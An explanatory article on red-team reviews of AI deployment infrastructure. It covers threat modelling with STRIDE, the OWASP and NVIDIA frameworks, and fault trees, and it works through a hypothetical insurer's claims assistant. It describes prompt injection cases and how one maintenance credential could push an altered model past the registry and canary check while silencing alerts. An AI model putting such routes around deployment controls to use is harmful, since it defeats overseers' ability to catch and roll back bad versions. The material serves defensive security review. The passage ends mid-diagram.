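# Red-Team Review of AI Deployment Infrastructure: Finding the Control Points Whose Failure Matters Most

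## What the review is and what it looks at

A red-team review of AI deployment infrastructure examines the systems that will store, release, run, connect, monitor and withdraw an AI model. A red team looks for ways a plan or system could fail or be made to fail, sometimes by acting as an adversary. In this review, the team works before the system goes into service, mostly from designs, early code and conversations with the people who will run it. It looks for the few places where one failure would compromise the whole system, while engineers can still move, duplicate or remove them.

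Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) propose this review in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, which they circulated in July 2025 and published in conference proceedings that October. They divide the life of an AI system into seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. For deployment, they first advise the red team to return to the inception and development stages, examine the infrastructure there and identify "critical control points" for several kinds of failure. These include security breaches, unreliable service and harm to users.

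At inception, there is no deployment to attack. The team has only an idea of who will use the system, a guess at what it will connect to and, if it does its job, a list of things the owners cannot allow the system to do. By development, the team can read the first release scripts, third-party libraries and access rules. Majumdar and colleagues leave the design stage out of that one sentence, but their advice for design covers much of the same ground. They want red teams to ask how components might interact unexpectedly and how someone could intercept or corrupt the data flowing between them, and to make sure that engineers build in monitoring and control from the beginning. The proposal therefore seems to cover everything up to the first release.

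The paper also separates system-level ("macro") from model-level ("micro") red teaming. Model-level work tests the model itself for the limits of its abilities, unusual cases, and risks that would otherwise surface in use. System-level work covers the whole lifecycle and everything around the model, including people and procedures. Microsoft has published red-team case studies of both kinds. In one, a video-processing application built around a generative model had a server-side request forgery flaw, a long-known kind of bug that lets an outsider make a server send requests on their behalf. Testing the model alone would not have found this flaw. In another, the team used prompt injection, meaning input that a model mistakes for instructions, to trick a model that reads images.

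Majumdar and colleagues think that current practice focuses far too much on the model, and they want findings to pass in both directions. If model testers learn that a model readily follows instructions hidden in documents, whoever decides what that model may read and change needs to know.

### From stored model to answered request

Deployment systems vary in design, and a small company may rent most of the parts from a cloud provider, but the parts are much the same everywhere. Training produces the weights, very large files of numbers that determine how the model behaves. Once someone approves a version, it goes into the model registry, which stores approved versions and their records. The deployment pipeline, a sequence of automated and human steps, then carries the model into production, the live environment that serves real users. The pipeline may also carry the system prompt (the operator's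 standing instructions to the model) and the settings for filters and permissions, though in some organisations these take a separate route. Many pipelines end in a canary release, which sends a small share of traffic to the new version before everyone receives it. If something looks wrong, the operators perform a rollback, which returns production to an earlier version.

The new version runs on inference servers, machines that load the weights and compute answers. A user's request arrives through a gateway, which checks the user's identity and usage limits. An input filter then screens the request for content the operator does not allow. Other software assembles the model's full input text, often adding documents from a database. If the application lets the model use tools, for example to search a mailbox or issue a refund, the model acts through a service account, which is a software identity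 with its own credentials and permissions. A secrets store holds those credentials. An output filter checks the answer before it reaches the user. Monitoring software collects logs and measurements from all of these parts and alerts the staff on duty when a measurement goes out of range.

Majumdar and colleagues call the pipeline both a security target and a single point of failure, meaning a component whose failure alone causes the loss under study. It is a target because the mechanisms that distribute and update models can introduce vulnerabilities, and because an attacker who compromises a library or development tool can compromise everything downstream. Every server runs what the pipeline delivers, so altering its output can affect them all. It is a single point of failure because a bad update can leave servers on inconsistent versions or take the service down. Majumdar and colleagues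 therefore want teams to test failed releases and rollbacks in advance, and to check that the system keeps some of its functions when an update goes wrong.

The paper's claim about the single point of failure concerns availability and needs a qualification. If the pipeline only stops, the service usually keeps running, because the servers still have the version they were already using. But the stoppage prevents repairs, which matters a great deal when a harmful version is live and rollback depends on the same pipeline. The claim is arguably stronger for integrity, which the paper covers less at this point. If the pipeline accepts one altered model and nothing later checks it, that model can reach every user.

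### Two senses of "control point"

The paper never defines "critical control point", and the phrase can mean two things. It can mean a step or component where people or software can prevent, catch or reverse a failure, such as the approval step, the canary release or the output filter. People also use it for a place whose failure is fatal, and many such places offer no control. The power supply to a company's only data centre can take down the whole service, but nobody could use it to catch a bad model. It is also common for a control to fail without fatal results. If nobody watches the canary release, it has failed as a control, but the damage may be small if monitoring raises an alarm a few minutes into the full release.

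The difference matters because the remedies differ. A component whose failure would be fatal, but which controls nothing, needs a spare or a design that works without it. A weak control needs a better check or another check behind it. Listing every place where control is possible also doesn't help a team decide where to spend a week, because the list would include nearly every step in the deployment.

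FAO's *Good Hygiene Practices (GHP) and HACCP Toolbox for Food Safety* (2023), guidance from the United Nations' food agency, defines a critical control point as a step at which control can be applied and which is essential to preventing or eliminating a hazard or reducing it to an acceptable level. Food producers can use a decision tree to judge whether a step meets both conditions. Applied to an AI deployment, the term means a control point that is essential because nothing later reliably makes up for its failure.

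The word "reliably" matters because a second control may catch only some of the harm when the first one fails. Suppose the servers check a digital signature on the weights before loading them, and the check passes an altered file. The output filter may still catch some of the altered model's answers, but it will miss the ones that look ordinary, so the signature check is critical. An input filter may not be critical if there is a strong output filter behind it. Whether a control is critical also depends on the type of loss. Rollback may be the most important control when a harmful version is live, but it doesn't help with stolen weights, because the thief still has the copy.

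### Origins and neighbouring practices

The term "red team" comes from war games. In Majumdar and colleagues' account, the Prussian army of the early 19th century adopted a tabletop game, *Kriegsspiel*, in which blue pieces stood for its own forces and red for the enemy, and the RAND Corporation used the same colours for the United States and the Soviet Union in Cold War simulations. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency began having independent evaluators play the attacker against classified systems, and in the 1990s companies hired "tiger teams" for similar work. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Pentagon and the CIA set up units to challenge the consensus in their own planning and analysis, and an army school at Fort Leavenworth taught officers to question the assumptions in a plan. Red-teaming can therefore mean attacking a system or challenging a plan, and a review of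 infrastructure that barely exists yet mostly involves the second.

The main difference from a penetration test is that this review works from drawings rather than a running system. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha, Deng and colleagues, 2024) contrasts red teaming, which models an adversary and maps vulnerabilities from the adversary's side, with penetration testing, in which security experts actively try to find vulnerabilities in a computer system. A penetration test can prove that a particular server lets an intruder in, which a review of drawings cannot. But the server has to exist first, and by then the decision to give it access to every customer record may be a year old.

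An audit compares a system or organisation with criteria set in advance. Feffer and colleagues cite earlier work that lists audits and red teaming as separate ways to make an AI system more transparent. An auditor might confirm that two people approve every release, as the company's policy requires. A red team would also ask what happens if both approve from the same dashboard and it shows the wrong version.

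Most people now use "AI red teaming" to mean prompt-based testing, in which participants interact with a language model and try to draw incorrect or harmful behaviour out of it. Testing through a chat window can reveal a great deal about the model but next to nothing about who could replace it overnight, because a red team's choice of tools determines what it can find. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this point with a bank that hires a red team. Lockpicks help the team test the building's locks but get in the way when it tests whether staff can be persuaded.

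These failures can happen without an attacker. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich, Chawla et al., 2025) describes how Microsoft's AI red team plays both attackers and ordinary users who run into a failure by accident. A review of infrastructure should probably add the company's own staff to these roles, since a tired engineer who releases the wrong version by mistake can do as much damage as an intruder who does it on purpose.

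### AI red teams, cyber red teams and software testing

The published literature suggests that AI red teams pay little attention to this infrastructure. *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, a September 2025 position paper by Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, compared the engagement stages mentioned in 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming. None of the AI papers reported pre-engagement work (agreeing the scope and the rules), scanning, vulnerability analysis or the exploitation of ordinary software flaws. All of them reported an attack on an AI component, which none of the cyber papers did. A team uses scanning and vulnerability analysis to find out what surrounds a model and where it is weak, so their absence matters directly for infrastructure. Both communities could easily overlook the places where model and software connect, such as the permissions on a model's service account.

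These are counts of what papers described, taken from an earlier review at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, where several of the authors work. A research paper on a new way to get past a model's refusals has little reason to describe how anyone negotiated the rules of engagement, and commercial teams keep much of their work private. Microsoft's forgery case shows that at least one AI red team does look at ordinary software, and Resilient Cyber reports that OWASP, a software security foundation, includes deployment pipelines in its guide to red teaming generative AI. The institute's March 2026 slides repeat the criticism, listing a narrow focus on the model and a weak connection to real-world harm as the two main deficiencies (SEI, 2026), but they draw on the same research and add no independent evidence.

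Sinha and colleagues conclude that AI red teaming should become a specialised branch of cyber red teaming. They argue that attackers take the easiest way in, whether through the model or the software. They add that components that are each secure can be vulnerable in combination, and that engineers can build a secure system from insecure parts with the right controls. The paper also presents the opposing view, that AI systems differ in kind from other software and need their own disclosure centres and bug bounties, and that treating AI red teaming as cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a rapidly changing field. That dispute is still open for models, but the opposing view has less force for deployment infrastructure because most of it is ordinary software.

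They also point out that many weaknesses in AI models have no known fix. Researchers have studied adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that fool an image classifier, for over a decade with little progress on robustness. Where developers cannot repair the model, Sinha and colleagues recommend layers of defence around it and designs that do not rely on the model being secure. The filters, permissions and monitoring then have to provide protection that a patch would provide in other software, so a mistake in them is more serious.

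The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) goes further and places AI red teaming inside general software testing. Spring and Bawa, in *AI Red Teaming*, a post on the agency's website that Baksh (2024), in *CISA urges use of traditional software evaluation framework for ‘red-teaming’ AI*, dates to 26 November, define it as third-party safety and security evaluation of AI systems. On their account it is one part of AI testing, evaluation, verification and validation, which is in turn one part of the same discipline for software, with more than four decades of practice behind it. They answer three supposed differences between AI and other software:

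- Software has always carried safety risks. In 1986 flaws in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths. The fault was a race condition, in which operations run in the wrong order, and such faults are often hard to reproduce.
- Ordinary software also needs testing for reliability in situations its designers did not foresee. Automated brakes have to cope with slick roads and unexpected pedestrians.
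- Ordinary software is unpredictable too. In 2021 a flaw in NGINX, a popular web server, meant that a change of a byte or a few bytes in the input could give an attacker total control of the machine.

The Therac-25 case applies directly, because a deployment also has a race condition if a new system prompt reaches the servers before the model it belongs to. The last argument is weaker than the others. Spring and Bawa claim that software is "fundamentally probabilistic" and support this partly with Rice's theorem, but that theorem is about what no general procedure can decide about programs and has nothing to do with chance. A program can be impossible to predict in general and still do the same thing every time it gets the same input. Operators commonly set language models to vary their answers, so testing a model takes repeated trials, which testing an access rule usually does not. The conclusion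 still holds well enough for the pipeline, the gateway and the secrets store.

Majumdar and colleagues cite CISA's position with approval and recommend pairing red teaming with this kind of testing, but the two accounts differ on who does the work. CISA's definition requires a third party. The early review that Majumdar and colleagues describe is a collaboration that includes the organisation's own managers, lawyers and engineers, and much of it happens before there is a system to give to an outsider. Insiders know where the undocumented connections are, but if they also drew the diagram under review, they are poorly placed to notice what it leaves out.

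## Setting the scope and mapping the deployment

A review begins with four decisions: which losses the owners will not accept, which adversaries and accidents to consider, what the team may do, and who joins it. The team then draws a diagram of the deployment and asks what could go wrong at each part.

### An insurer's claims assistant

Suppose an insurer wants an AI assistant to answer customers' questions about their claims. Customers type their questions on the insurer's website. The assistant can look up a claim and change its status, for instance from "waiting for documents" to "closed". The insurer takes a model from an outside supplier, adapts it and runs it on two servers of its own.

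The insurer's model team puts each new version into a model registry, where a release manager approves it. A release pipeline copies the approved version to the first server, which receives a small share of the questions while the second server keeps running the old version. A canary check then compares the new version's error rate with a fixed limit. If the rate exceeds the limit, the release stops. Otherwise, the pipeline updates the second server.

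Every answer passes through an output filter, which blocks other people's personal details and promises of money. The assistant reaches the claims records only through a claims-database tool, which has its own service account. Monitoring software alerts the engineer on duty if errors or claim changes rise above their usual range. The engineer can then start a rollback on both servers.

On paper, this deployment looks well protected. A faulty or altered model has to get past an approval, a canary check and a filter, and if it does, the alerts and the rollback should limit the damage.

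### Losses, adversaries, rules and people

A loss is an outcome the owners will not accept, and a hazard is a system state that can lead to it. The insurer's managers might name four losses:

- a harmful model version serves customers and stays in service
- one customer's records reach another person
- customers cannot use the service for more than a day
- the insurer cannot explain why a claim changed

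An unapproved model version in the registry is a hazard, and it becomes a loss once customers get answers from it. When asked to list losses, managers often name causes instead, such as "someone hacks the pipeline". Asking them what would happen next helps, because a review that starts from causes tends to cover only the failures somebody has already thought of.

Some evidence supports putting this step first. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compared two techniques in an industrial case study. Participants who considered risk at the start found twice as many high-priority threats and discussed in more detail whether an attack was feasible. Those who left risk to the end found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished earlier. The study found no difference in productivity, or in how soon participants found the high-priority threats. A case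 study cannot rule out that one group was simply more skilled. Still, for a review meant to find only the few worst points, finding more high-priority threats is more useful than finding more lower-priority ones or finishing earlier.

The next step is to decide which stage of the lifecycle to examine, which part (the model, the infrastructure or the wider ecosystem), and where the risk comes from. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) recommends this, repeating advice from NIST, the US standards institute. For the insurer, the obvious source of risk is an outsider using the chat window, but others include a supplier whose software library someone has tampered with, an employee with access to the pipeline, and someone who has stolen that employee's password. Majumdar and colleagues, citing earlier research, write that most AI experts fail to consider insiders. Accidents need a separate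 list. An engineer might release last month's version by mistake, a credential might expire on a Sunday, or a supplier might change a library without notice.

The team does not have to explain how each adversary gets in. In an "assumed-breach" assessment, which OWASP suggests for systems deeply integrated into existing business processes, the team grants the adversary some access from the start and examines how far that access reaches. This suits infrastructure well because the team can work out what a stolen pipeline password would allow without knowing how someone might steal it.

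Reviewing drawings requires fewer rules than carrying out a live attack. OWASP lists rules for authorisation, data logging, reporting, communication, handling collected data afterwards, and deconfliction (a way to tell the exercise from a real intrusion). For the claims assistant, the most useful permission is probably read-only access to the real settings, including who may write to the registry and where the alerts go. Without it, the team can review only what the engineers tell them. The insurer should also decide who may keep a copy of the finished map, because a list of the system's weakest points would also help an attacker.

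Someone also needs the authority to change the design or hold back the release, and the team should know who that is before it finds anything. Majumdar and colleagues regard red teaming as being for show if nobody tracks the findings, ranks them and checks the fixes, though they do not expect an organisation to fix every risk.

OWASP recommends a team of AI engineers and security experts, with ethics or compliance specialists if possible. *NVIDIA AI Red Team: An Introduction* describes a team of data scientists and offensive security professionals, who break into systems for a living. NVIDIA prefers to keep these skills in one team because members learn from each other. Neither list includes the people who would have to operate the controls. The insurer would benefit from adding a claims handler, who knows what a wrongly closed claim does to a customer, and an engineer who has been on duty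 at night. Whoever built the pipeline should answer the team's questions but shouldn't decide whether the answers are good enough.

### What the team can examine, and when

| Stage | What the team can examine | What a change usually costs |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | Plans, supplier choices, draft contracts, the list of systems the assistant will connect to | A discussion and a rewritten plan, or a different supplier |
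| Development | Infrastructure code, permissions, release scripts, libraries, the staging copy | Some days of engineering, plus changes to whatever already depends on the part |
| Just before release | Final settings, real accounts, logs from rehearsals, a working rollback | Rework, repeated tests and perhaps a missed launch date |

Infrastructure code is a set of files describing servers, networks and permissions, which software uses to create them. Staging is a copy of the live environment used for testing.

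The costs in the table are ordered roughly and vary with the kind of change. Removing one permission may take a minute at any stage, but finding out what breaks without it gets harder as engineers write more scripts that use it. A supplier choice becomes expensive to change much sooner, sometimes on the day someone signs the contract. If the insurer rented its model through a supplier's online interface instead of running it on its own servers, it would have no model registry to protect. It would depend on the supplier to announce changes and keep old versions available, and the time to ask for both is during contract negotiations.

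*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) argues that analysts need at least a first sketch of the architecture before they start a detailed analysis, because a system that keeps all its data in one place faces different threats from one that spreads it out. At inception, the review can therefore settle which losses to consider and question the suppliers, but the team can't draw the diagram until there is a design. The team should expect to redraw it at least once before release.

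Some faults appear only at the last stage, when reviewers can find evidence of unplanned accounts and connections in the rehearsal logs. By then the launch has a date, and managers may prefer to accept a risk they would have designed out six months earlier. It is better to start the map well before then and use the weeks before release to confirm it.

### Drawing the map in layers

Threat modelling means working through a design to find the ways someone could misuse it. It usually starts with a data-flow diagram, which has four kinds of element: external entities (people or systems outside the analysts' control), processes (running software), data stores, and the data flows that connect them. Analysts begin with a context diagram that shows the whole system as one process with its users around it. They then break that process into its main parts, and divide those further if the system is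 complicated enough.

The claims assistant has eight processes: the pipeline, the canary check, the two servers, the filter, the database tool, the monitoring software and the rollback job. It has two data stores, the registry and the claims database. The flows usually outnumber everything else. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small company's system that reads customers' emails and writes market reports, partly with language models. The system's diagram has ten processes, seven data stores, two external entities and 27 flows.

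The next layer is the trust boundaries, where data or commands pass between parties with different permissions. For the insurer, one runs between the customer and the servers. Another runs between the servers and the database tool. Customers can manipulate the model's output, so the tool should not treat that output as an order from the insurer. A third, easily forgotten, runs between the supplier and the registry.

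Software dependencies need a separate layer because they hardly appear in a data-flow diagram. The diagram shows a server as one shape, but the server runs an operating system, a program that loads the weights, and perhaps several hundred libraries that other people maintain. A software bill of materials (a list of the components in a piece of software) can supply the detail. The map itself may only need to mark which processes share a library or a base image (the ready-made package of system files from which engineers build a server). The two servers almost certainly share both, so a fault in a shared library or the base image could affect both servers at once.

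The next step is to list the identities, human and software, and what each can read, write, start and switch off, preferably in a table rather than a drawing. For example, the pipeline's account reads the registry and writes to the servers, while the database tool's account reads and changes claims. The table should record the permissions each identity actually has, including those inherited from a group, because an account with no directly granted permissions can still have a great deal of power.

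The last layer is the people who can approve, stop or reverse a release. The team should record their names, hours and substitutes as well as their job titles. If only one person can start a rollback, the insurer cannot roll back while that person is on a plane. The team should also ask who can stop the assistant from changing claims while leaving it able to answer questions. In many organisations nobody has considered this, and the team should report that gap as a finding.

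The insurer's first map shows all eight processes correctly but omits a maintenance script's service account. That account can write to the registry, loosen the canary check's limit and silence alerts. A fully accurate diagram of processes and flows could still omit it.

### STRIDE's six classes of threat

Once the drawing is done, the team needs a systematic way to identify what could go wrong. STRIDE, a method from Microsoft, sorts threats into six classes whose initials form its name. Each class applies only to certain kinds of element in the drawing.

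| Class | Meaning | Applies to | A question for the claims assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone passes as another user or program | External entities, processes | Could another program pose as the release pipeline? |
| Tampering | Someone changes data or software without permission | Processes, stores, flows | Who can alter a model file in the registry? |
| Repudiation | Someone can deny having done something | External entities, processes | Does the log show who loosened the canary limit? |
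| Information disclosure | Someone sees what they should not | Processes, stores, flows | Do the logs contain customers' claims? |
| Denial of service | Users cannot get at the system | Processes, stores, flows | Can one customer's long questions occupy both servers? |
| Elevation of privilege | Someone gains permissions they should not have | Processes | Can text in a question make the tool open another person's claim? |

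Scandariato and colleagues describe the method in four steps. Analysts first draw the diagram and list their assumptions, such as whether the system encrypts its connections. They then match each element with the threat classes that apply to it. For each match, they go through a checklist of concrete threats, which STRIDE's handbook arranges as twelve trees, and discard those that the assumptions rule out. Finally, they write up each remaining threat, often as a short story of how someone misuses the system and where the insurer could prevent or notice the misuse.

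The matching produces a lot of questions. The insurer's eight processes, with six classes each, give 48 combinations before counting stores or flows. For the market-report system, the same rule gives 60 combinations for the processes, 21 for the stores, 81 for the flows and 4 for the external entities, 166 in all. Analysts reduce the number by treating similar elements as one, which is sensible for two servers if they really are identical.

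STRIDE would rightly lead the insurer's team to ask who can tamper with the registry, since tampering applies to every data store. Whether they answer correctly depends on which sources they check. According to the drawing, only the model team and the release manager can alter its contents.

### How much a STRIDE analysis finds

Scandariato and colleagues measured the method with 57 master's students in computer science over three years of a university course. They call it a descriptive study rather than a controlled experiment, because it took place under laboratory conditions but did not compare STRIDE with anything else. In the first two years, 41 students in ten teams analysed a digital publishing system for newspapers, using about 50 pages of documentation and no software tool. Two security experts then judged their reports independently and settled the few disagreements by discussion.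 They calculated two figures for each team:

precision = correct threats ÷ (correct threats + incorrect threats)

recall = correct threats ÷ (correct threats + overlooked threats)

On average, about four in five of the reported threats were real (precision 0.81), but the teams missed nearly two-thirds of the threats they could have found (recall 0.36). A typical team reported 21 correct threats and 5 incorrect ones and overlooked 39. Results varied widely between teams. One team missed only two threats, and another found 8 and missed 52. Denial of service had the most omissions, with nearly three missed threats for every correct one.

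To calculate recall, the experts counted only the applicable entries in STRIDE's own trees as existing threats, so a threat outside the trees could not count as overlooked. Recall therefore measured how completely the students used the trees, and a team that used them fully could still have missed something important about the system. The students were also beginners, though the authors note that they had more training than most practitioners at Microsoft, who reportedly had two hours at most.

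The researchers found no link between the hours a team spent and the number of correct threats it found. Most students rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty and did not seem to realise how much they had missed. Teams that had more difficulty searching for threats tended to find more of them. This is a correlation across ten teams, but it is a reason to be wary of a review that everyone found straightforward.

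In the third year, four teams analysed a version of the system with login and permission controls in place. Precision was 0.76 and recall 0.31, close to the earlier figures, but the average diagram grew from 14 elements to 47 and the average effort from 25 hours to 74. The comparison is weak because there were only four teams and one expert to judge them, but it suggests that the same analysis takes longer once a design is more complete, not counting the time needed to change anything.

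Precision may be lower under other conditions. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) reports average precision of 0.40 for groups that went through the diagram element by element and 0.43 for groups that considered interactions between elements. The groups spent an average of about two hours each, and one reported 7 correct threats and 63 incorrect ones. These low averages show how widely results vary with the task and the people, more than they contradict the earlier study. A team planning around these figures should have two groups analyse the drawing separately and compare their lists.

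The students' reports also show how the exercise helps. Before the STRIDE analysis in the third year, all four teams assumed that some form of login existed, even though their instructions told them to specify it. Afterwards they asked for strong passwords, session time limits and monitoring for suspicious login attempts, and they considered how customers could tell the real system from a fake one. Van Landuyt and Joosen (2021), in *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling*, observe that analysts usually leave such assumptions implicit. The insurer's team would do better to write "only two parties can write to the registry" at the top of the map, where someone can check it.

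### Newer methods and language models

Several researchers have adapted STRIDE, which predates today's AI systems. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied three of these adapted methods to the market-report system and compared the results with OWASP's list of ten main risks for language-model applications. All three methods covered disclosure of sensitive information, poisoning of data or models, and excessive use of computing power. Two covered prompt injection. None covered weaknesses in the software supply chain or excessive agency, which is OWASP's term for giving a model more power to act than it needs.

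Both gaps matter for the claims assistant, which depends on a supplier's model and can close a customer's claim. The study covered only the parts of one system that use a language model and the data going in and out of them, so it was unlikely to find much about a release pipeline. But the researchers also report that none of the three methods had a notation or a catalogue of threats for third-party libraries and container images (packages that hold a program with everything it needs to run), so an analyst would have to add them from elsewhere.

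Other researchers have given the analysis itself to a language model. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) compared their own GPT-5-based tool with Microsoft's rule-based Threat Modeling Tool. They chose two applications built with known weaknesses for training purposes, a cloud service with 7 and a banking application with 63, and gave both tools the architecture, a data-flow diagram and a description. An expert counted a weakness as covered if at least one reported threat described it or the condition that made it possible.

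In its best configuration, the language-model tool covered 65 of the 70 weaknesses, and Microsoft's tool covered 39. The largest difference was in the bank's AI customer support, where Microsoft's tool missed all ten weaknesses. With only the diagram, the language-model tool covered 46 of the bank's 63 weaknesses. It covered 54 with some of the project's documents and 52 with more of them. The two lists together covered 58.

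This measures only recall. The researchers did not count false alarms because, they argued, a threat can be valid without a matching weakness. A tool that produced a very long list of general warnings would therefore have scored well. The researchers also built one of the two tools, and its best result combines two runs, compared with a single run of the other tool. GPT-5 might have seen both applications in training, and the researchers tried to reduce this risk by changing the applications' names.

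Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable result in *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools*. They compared 56 threat models from six tools with the work of human novices and experts on two applications that use biometric login. The tools performed poorly by comparison and did worst on the threats that experts had found. The choice of prompt mattered about as much as the model's reasoning ability. The two studies are compatible, since the other study judged tools against planted weaknesses and this one against human judgement. Mollaeefar and colleagues also matched threats by automatically comparing their wording, which could miss a good threat that a tool had phrased unusually.

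The smaller tests provide limited evidence. In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025), five models sorted threats to 5G networks into STRIDE's classes, and the best was 72 per cent accurate, but sorting known threats is a different skill from finding them. *Auspex* (2025) reports that eight experts mostly approved of an assistant's output, but their approval does not show what the assistant left out. *ThreatForest* (2026) used a panel of language models as judges and warns that such judges can share blind spots with the model they assess. The two 2025 papers also tested models that newer ones have since replaced, so their results are a poor guide to what the best tools can do now.

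Language models seem useful as an extra analyst, especially for finding weaknesses in other language models. A team could reasonably run one several times and merge the lists. But in Adamov and colleagues' test, the researchers prepared the diagrams themselves and gave the tools nothing that would reveal an error in them. If the insurer gave such a tool its first map, the tool might well flag possible tampering with the registry, but it could not identify the maintenance account.

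### Checking the drawing against the real configuration

To find that account, someone has to compare the map with the three main records of the system: the infrastructure code, which describes what engineers meant to build; the live settings, which describe what exists now; and the logs, which record what has happened. These records often differ. An engineer who grants a permission by hand during an urgent repair changes the live settings but not the code. Logs show only the accounts that someone has already used.

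The team has to compare the map and the system in both directions. It confirms that each item on the map exists and works as drawn, then checks that each identity, connection and credential in the system appears on the map. The second pass takes longer and finds more, because engineers often leave things off a map but rarely draw things that don't exist. A full inventory may be too much for a large company, so it makes sense to start from the losses. For the insurer, this means finding out which identities can change the registry, the canary check and the monitoring software.

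The registry's live settings list three identities with permission to write, but the map shows only two. The missing one is the maintenance account. Engineers created it in staging to delete old test versions every night. Later they let it change the canary limit so that tests could run with faulty models, and then let it mute alerts while servers restarted. Each permission made sense when they granted it, but the account kept all three when the staging setup became the live one.

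Anyone with that one credential could put an altered model in the registry with a false record of approval, let it through the canary check and keep the engineer on duty from being alerted. The output filter would still stop some of the harmful answers, and the rollback would still work, although nobody would know to start it. Several protections that looked separate depend on the same account, and a fault tree can show how much that weakens them.

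An incomplete map often gives itself away before a full comparison. The usual signs are:

- a log entry from an identity that is nowhere on the map
- a credential in the secrets store that no component seems to use
- a data store with arrows going out and none coming in
- a setting that has changed although nobody on the list of approvers changed it
- two engineers who draw the same release differently
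- the answer "that happens automatically", when nobody can say which account does it

The fourth sign was visible in the insurer's case. The canary limit had changed during rehearsals, and the release manager had assumed that the model team changed it.

Software can do part of the mapping. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues point to earlier research that extracts data-flow diagrams from source code and suggest extending it to dependency lists, bills of materials and container definitions. This would produce a second diagram, made without the engineers' assumptions, to compare with the first. It would still miss whatever is not in the code, such as permissions granted by hand, a supplier's access for remote support, or the habit of phoning a colleague who has an old administrator's password. The team has to ask people about these, preferably while they walk through one recent release from start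 to finish.

At the start of a project, reviewers have no running system to compare the map with. The best substitute is a similar system the company already runs, since engineers tend to copy scripts and accounts from the last project.

### The OWASP and NVIDIA frameworks

A published checklist can also help reveal omissions. OWASP's January 2025 guide divides red teaming into four phases. The first tests the model, and the second tests the protections around it, such as filters and the documents it may draw on. The third, the system phase, covers infrastructure, integration and the supply chain. The fourth covers the running service, including how people rely on it and how AI components affect each other.

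The system phase is the closest to this review. Its checklist covers the deployment pipeline, the update mechanism, container images, library versions and the source of the model. It also includes tests of configuration consistency, the integrity of logs and backups, rollback, alert coverage, and how errors spread between services. A team that has mapped its deployment can check the map against this list. The guide lists techniques, leaving full methods to later publications, and does not rank them, so a test of rollback has the same standing as a test of whether one customer can use up another's share of the servers.

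The boundaries between the phases are also less clear than the numbering suggests. The guide introduces the system phase as a test of the parts other than the model, but the description at the top of the checklist focuses on the model's outputs and how the system handles them. The second phase contains the tests of how services authenticate to each other and whether someone can gain extra privileges, so a team that borrowed only the system phase would miss the items that deal with service accounts. Most of the items also assume a running system, although a team can turn many of them into questions about a design.

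NVIDIA's framework is earlier and shorter. It puts technical, reputational and compliance risks at the top and the eight phases of a model's life at the bottom, from the first idea through data, training, evaluation and deployment to monitoring and retirement. The assessment activities and the layers of infrastructure, from the development tools through the company network to the internet, are in between. NVIDIA says the framework is meant to organise existing processes and does not prescribe any. It gives a team a structure for its findings but few instructions for producing them.

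NVIDIA's most useful idea for a deployment map is the boundary between phases. It observes that each phase depends on the one before, so a compromise in one is likely to affect others, and it recommends different privileges for each. One example is pickle, a file format for models that can run hidden code when a program opens the file. A company might allow pickle files during development but require a safer format in production, so that researchers can keep using a convenient format without bringing its risk into production.

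The two frameworks would treat the maintenance account differently. Using OWASP's checklist, the insurer might test its version control, configuration and alerts separately and find no fault, because each works properly when nobody misuses the account. NVIDIA's separation of privileges leads more directly to the problem, which is that one account has access to both deployment and monitoring. But NVIDIA gives much less help with rollback or backups, which OWASP lists by name. The insurer could sensibly draw NVIDIA's boundaries first, then go through OWASP's items on each side of them.

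NVIDIA also suggests tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an imagined incident. In one of its scenarios, someone has left a store of production models open to the public and outsiders have changed the files. After its scenarios, NVIDIA asks who is responsible for the models and whether those people would know about a change. At the insurer, the release manager is responsible and would normally hear of a change from the engineer on duty, who relies on alerts that the maintenance account can switch off.

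## Finding combinations of failures with fault trees and attack graphs

STRIDE can prompt the insurer's team to ask who might tamper with the registry, but it doesn't show what else has to go wrong before a tampered model does lasting harm. Fault trees and attack graphs deal with such combinations. A fault tree starts from one loss and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An attack graph shows which systems an intruder could reach by using one permission after another.

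Aerospace engineers were using fault trees by the mid-1960s. The first large-scale application to a complex system was a 1975 study of reactor safety (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission explained the method in its 1981 *Fault tree handbook*, and *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) updated it for NASA. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) extends the method from finding what can go wrong to explaining why something did go wrong, which could help after an incident.

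### Building the tree

The team starts by writing the loss as a precise event. The insurer's managers wanted to avoid a harmful version that "stays in service", and the team turns this into "a wrong model version serves users for over an hour". Specifying an hour keeps alerts and rollbacks in the tree, because neither could prevent the event if it were "a wrong version answers one customer".

Each loss needs its own fault tree. Stamatelatos and colleagues show this with a simple flow system, in which any one of three failures can stop the flow, but several must occur together to cause an unwanted flow. Similarly, a canary check that rejects every new version does not contribute to the loss in the insurer's tree, but it would belong in a tree for late repairs.

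Below the loss, the team writes its immediate causes and joins them with gates. Under an AND gate, the event above happens only if all the events below it happen. Under an OR gate, one of them is enough. For the claims assistant, a bad version has to enter the release, the canary check has to miss it, and the attempt to reverse the release has to fail:

```
A wrong model version serves users for over an hour     AND
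|
+-- A bad version enters the release                    OR
|     +-- Registry overwritten                          0.001
|     +-- Pipeline misconfigured                        0.01
|
+-- The canary check misses it                          0.05
|
+-- Reversal fails                                      OR
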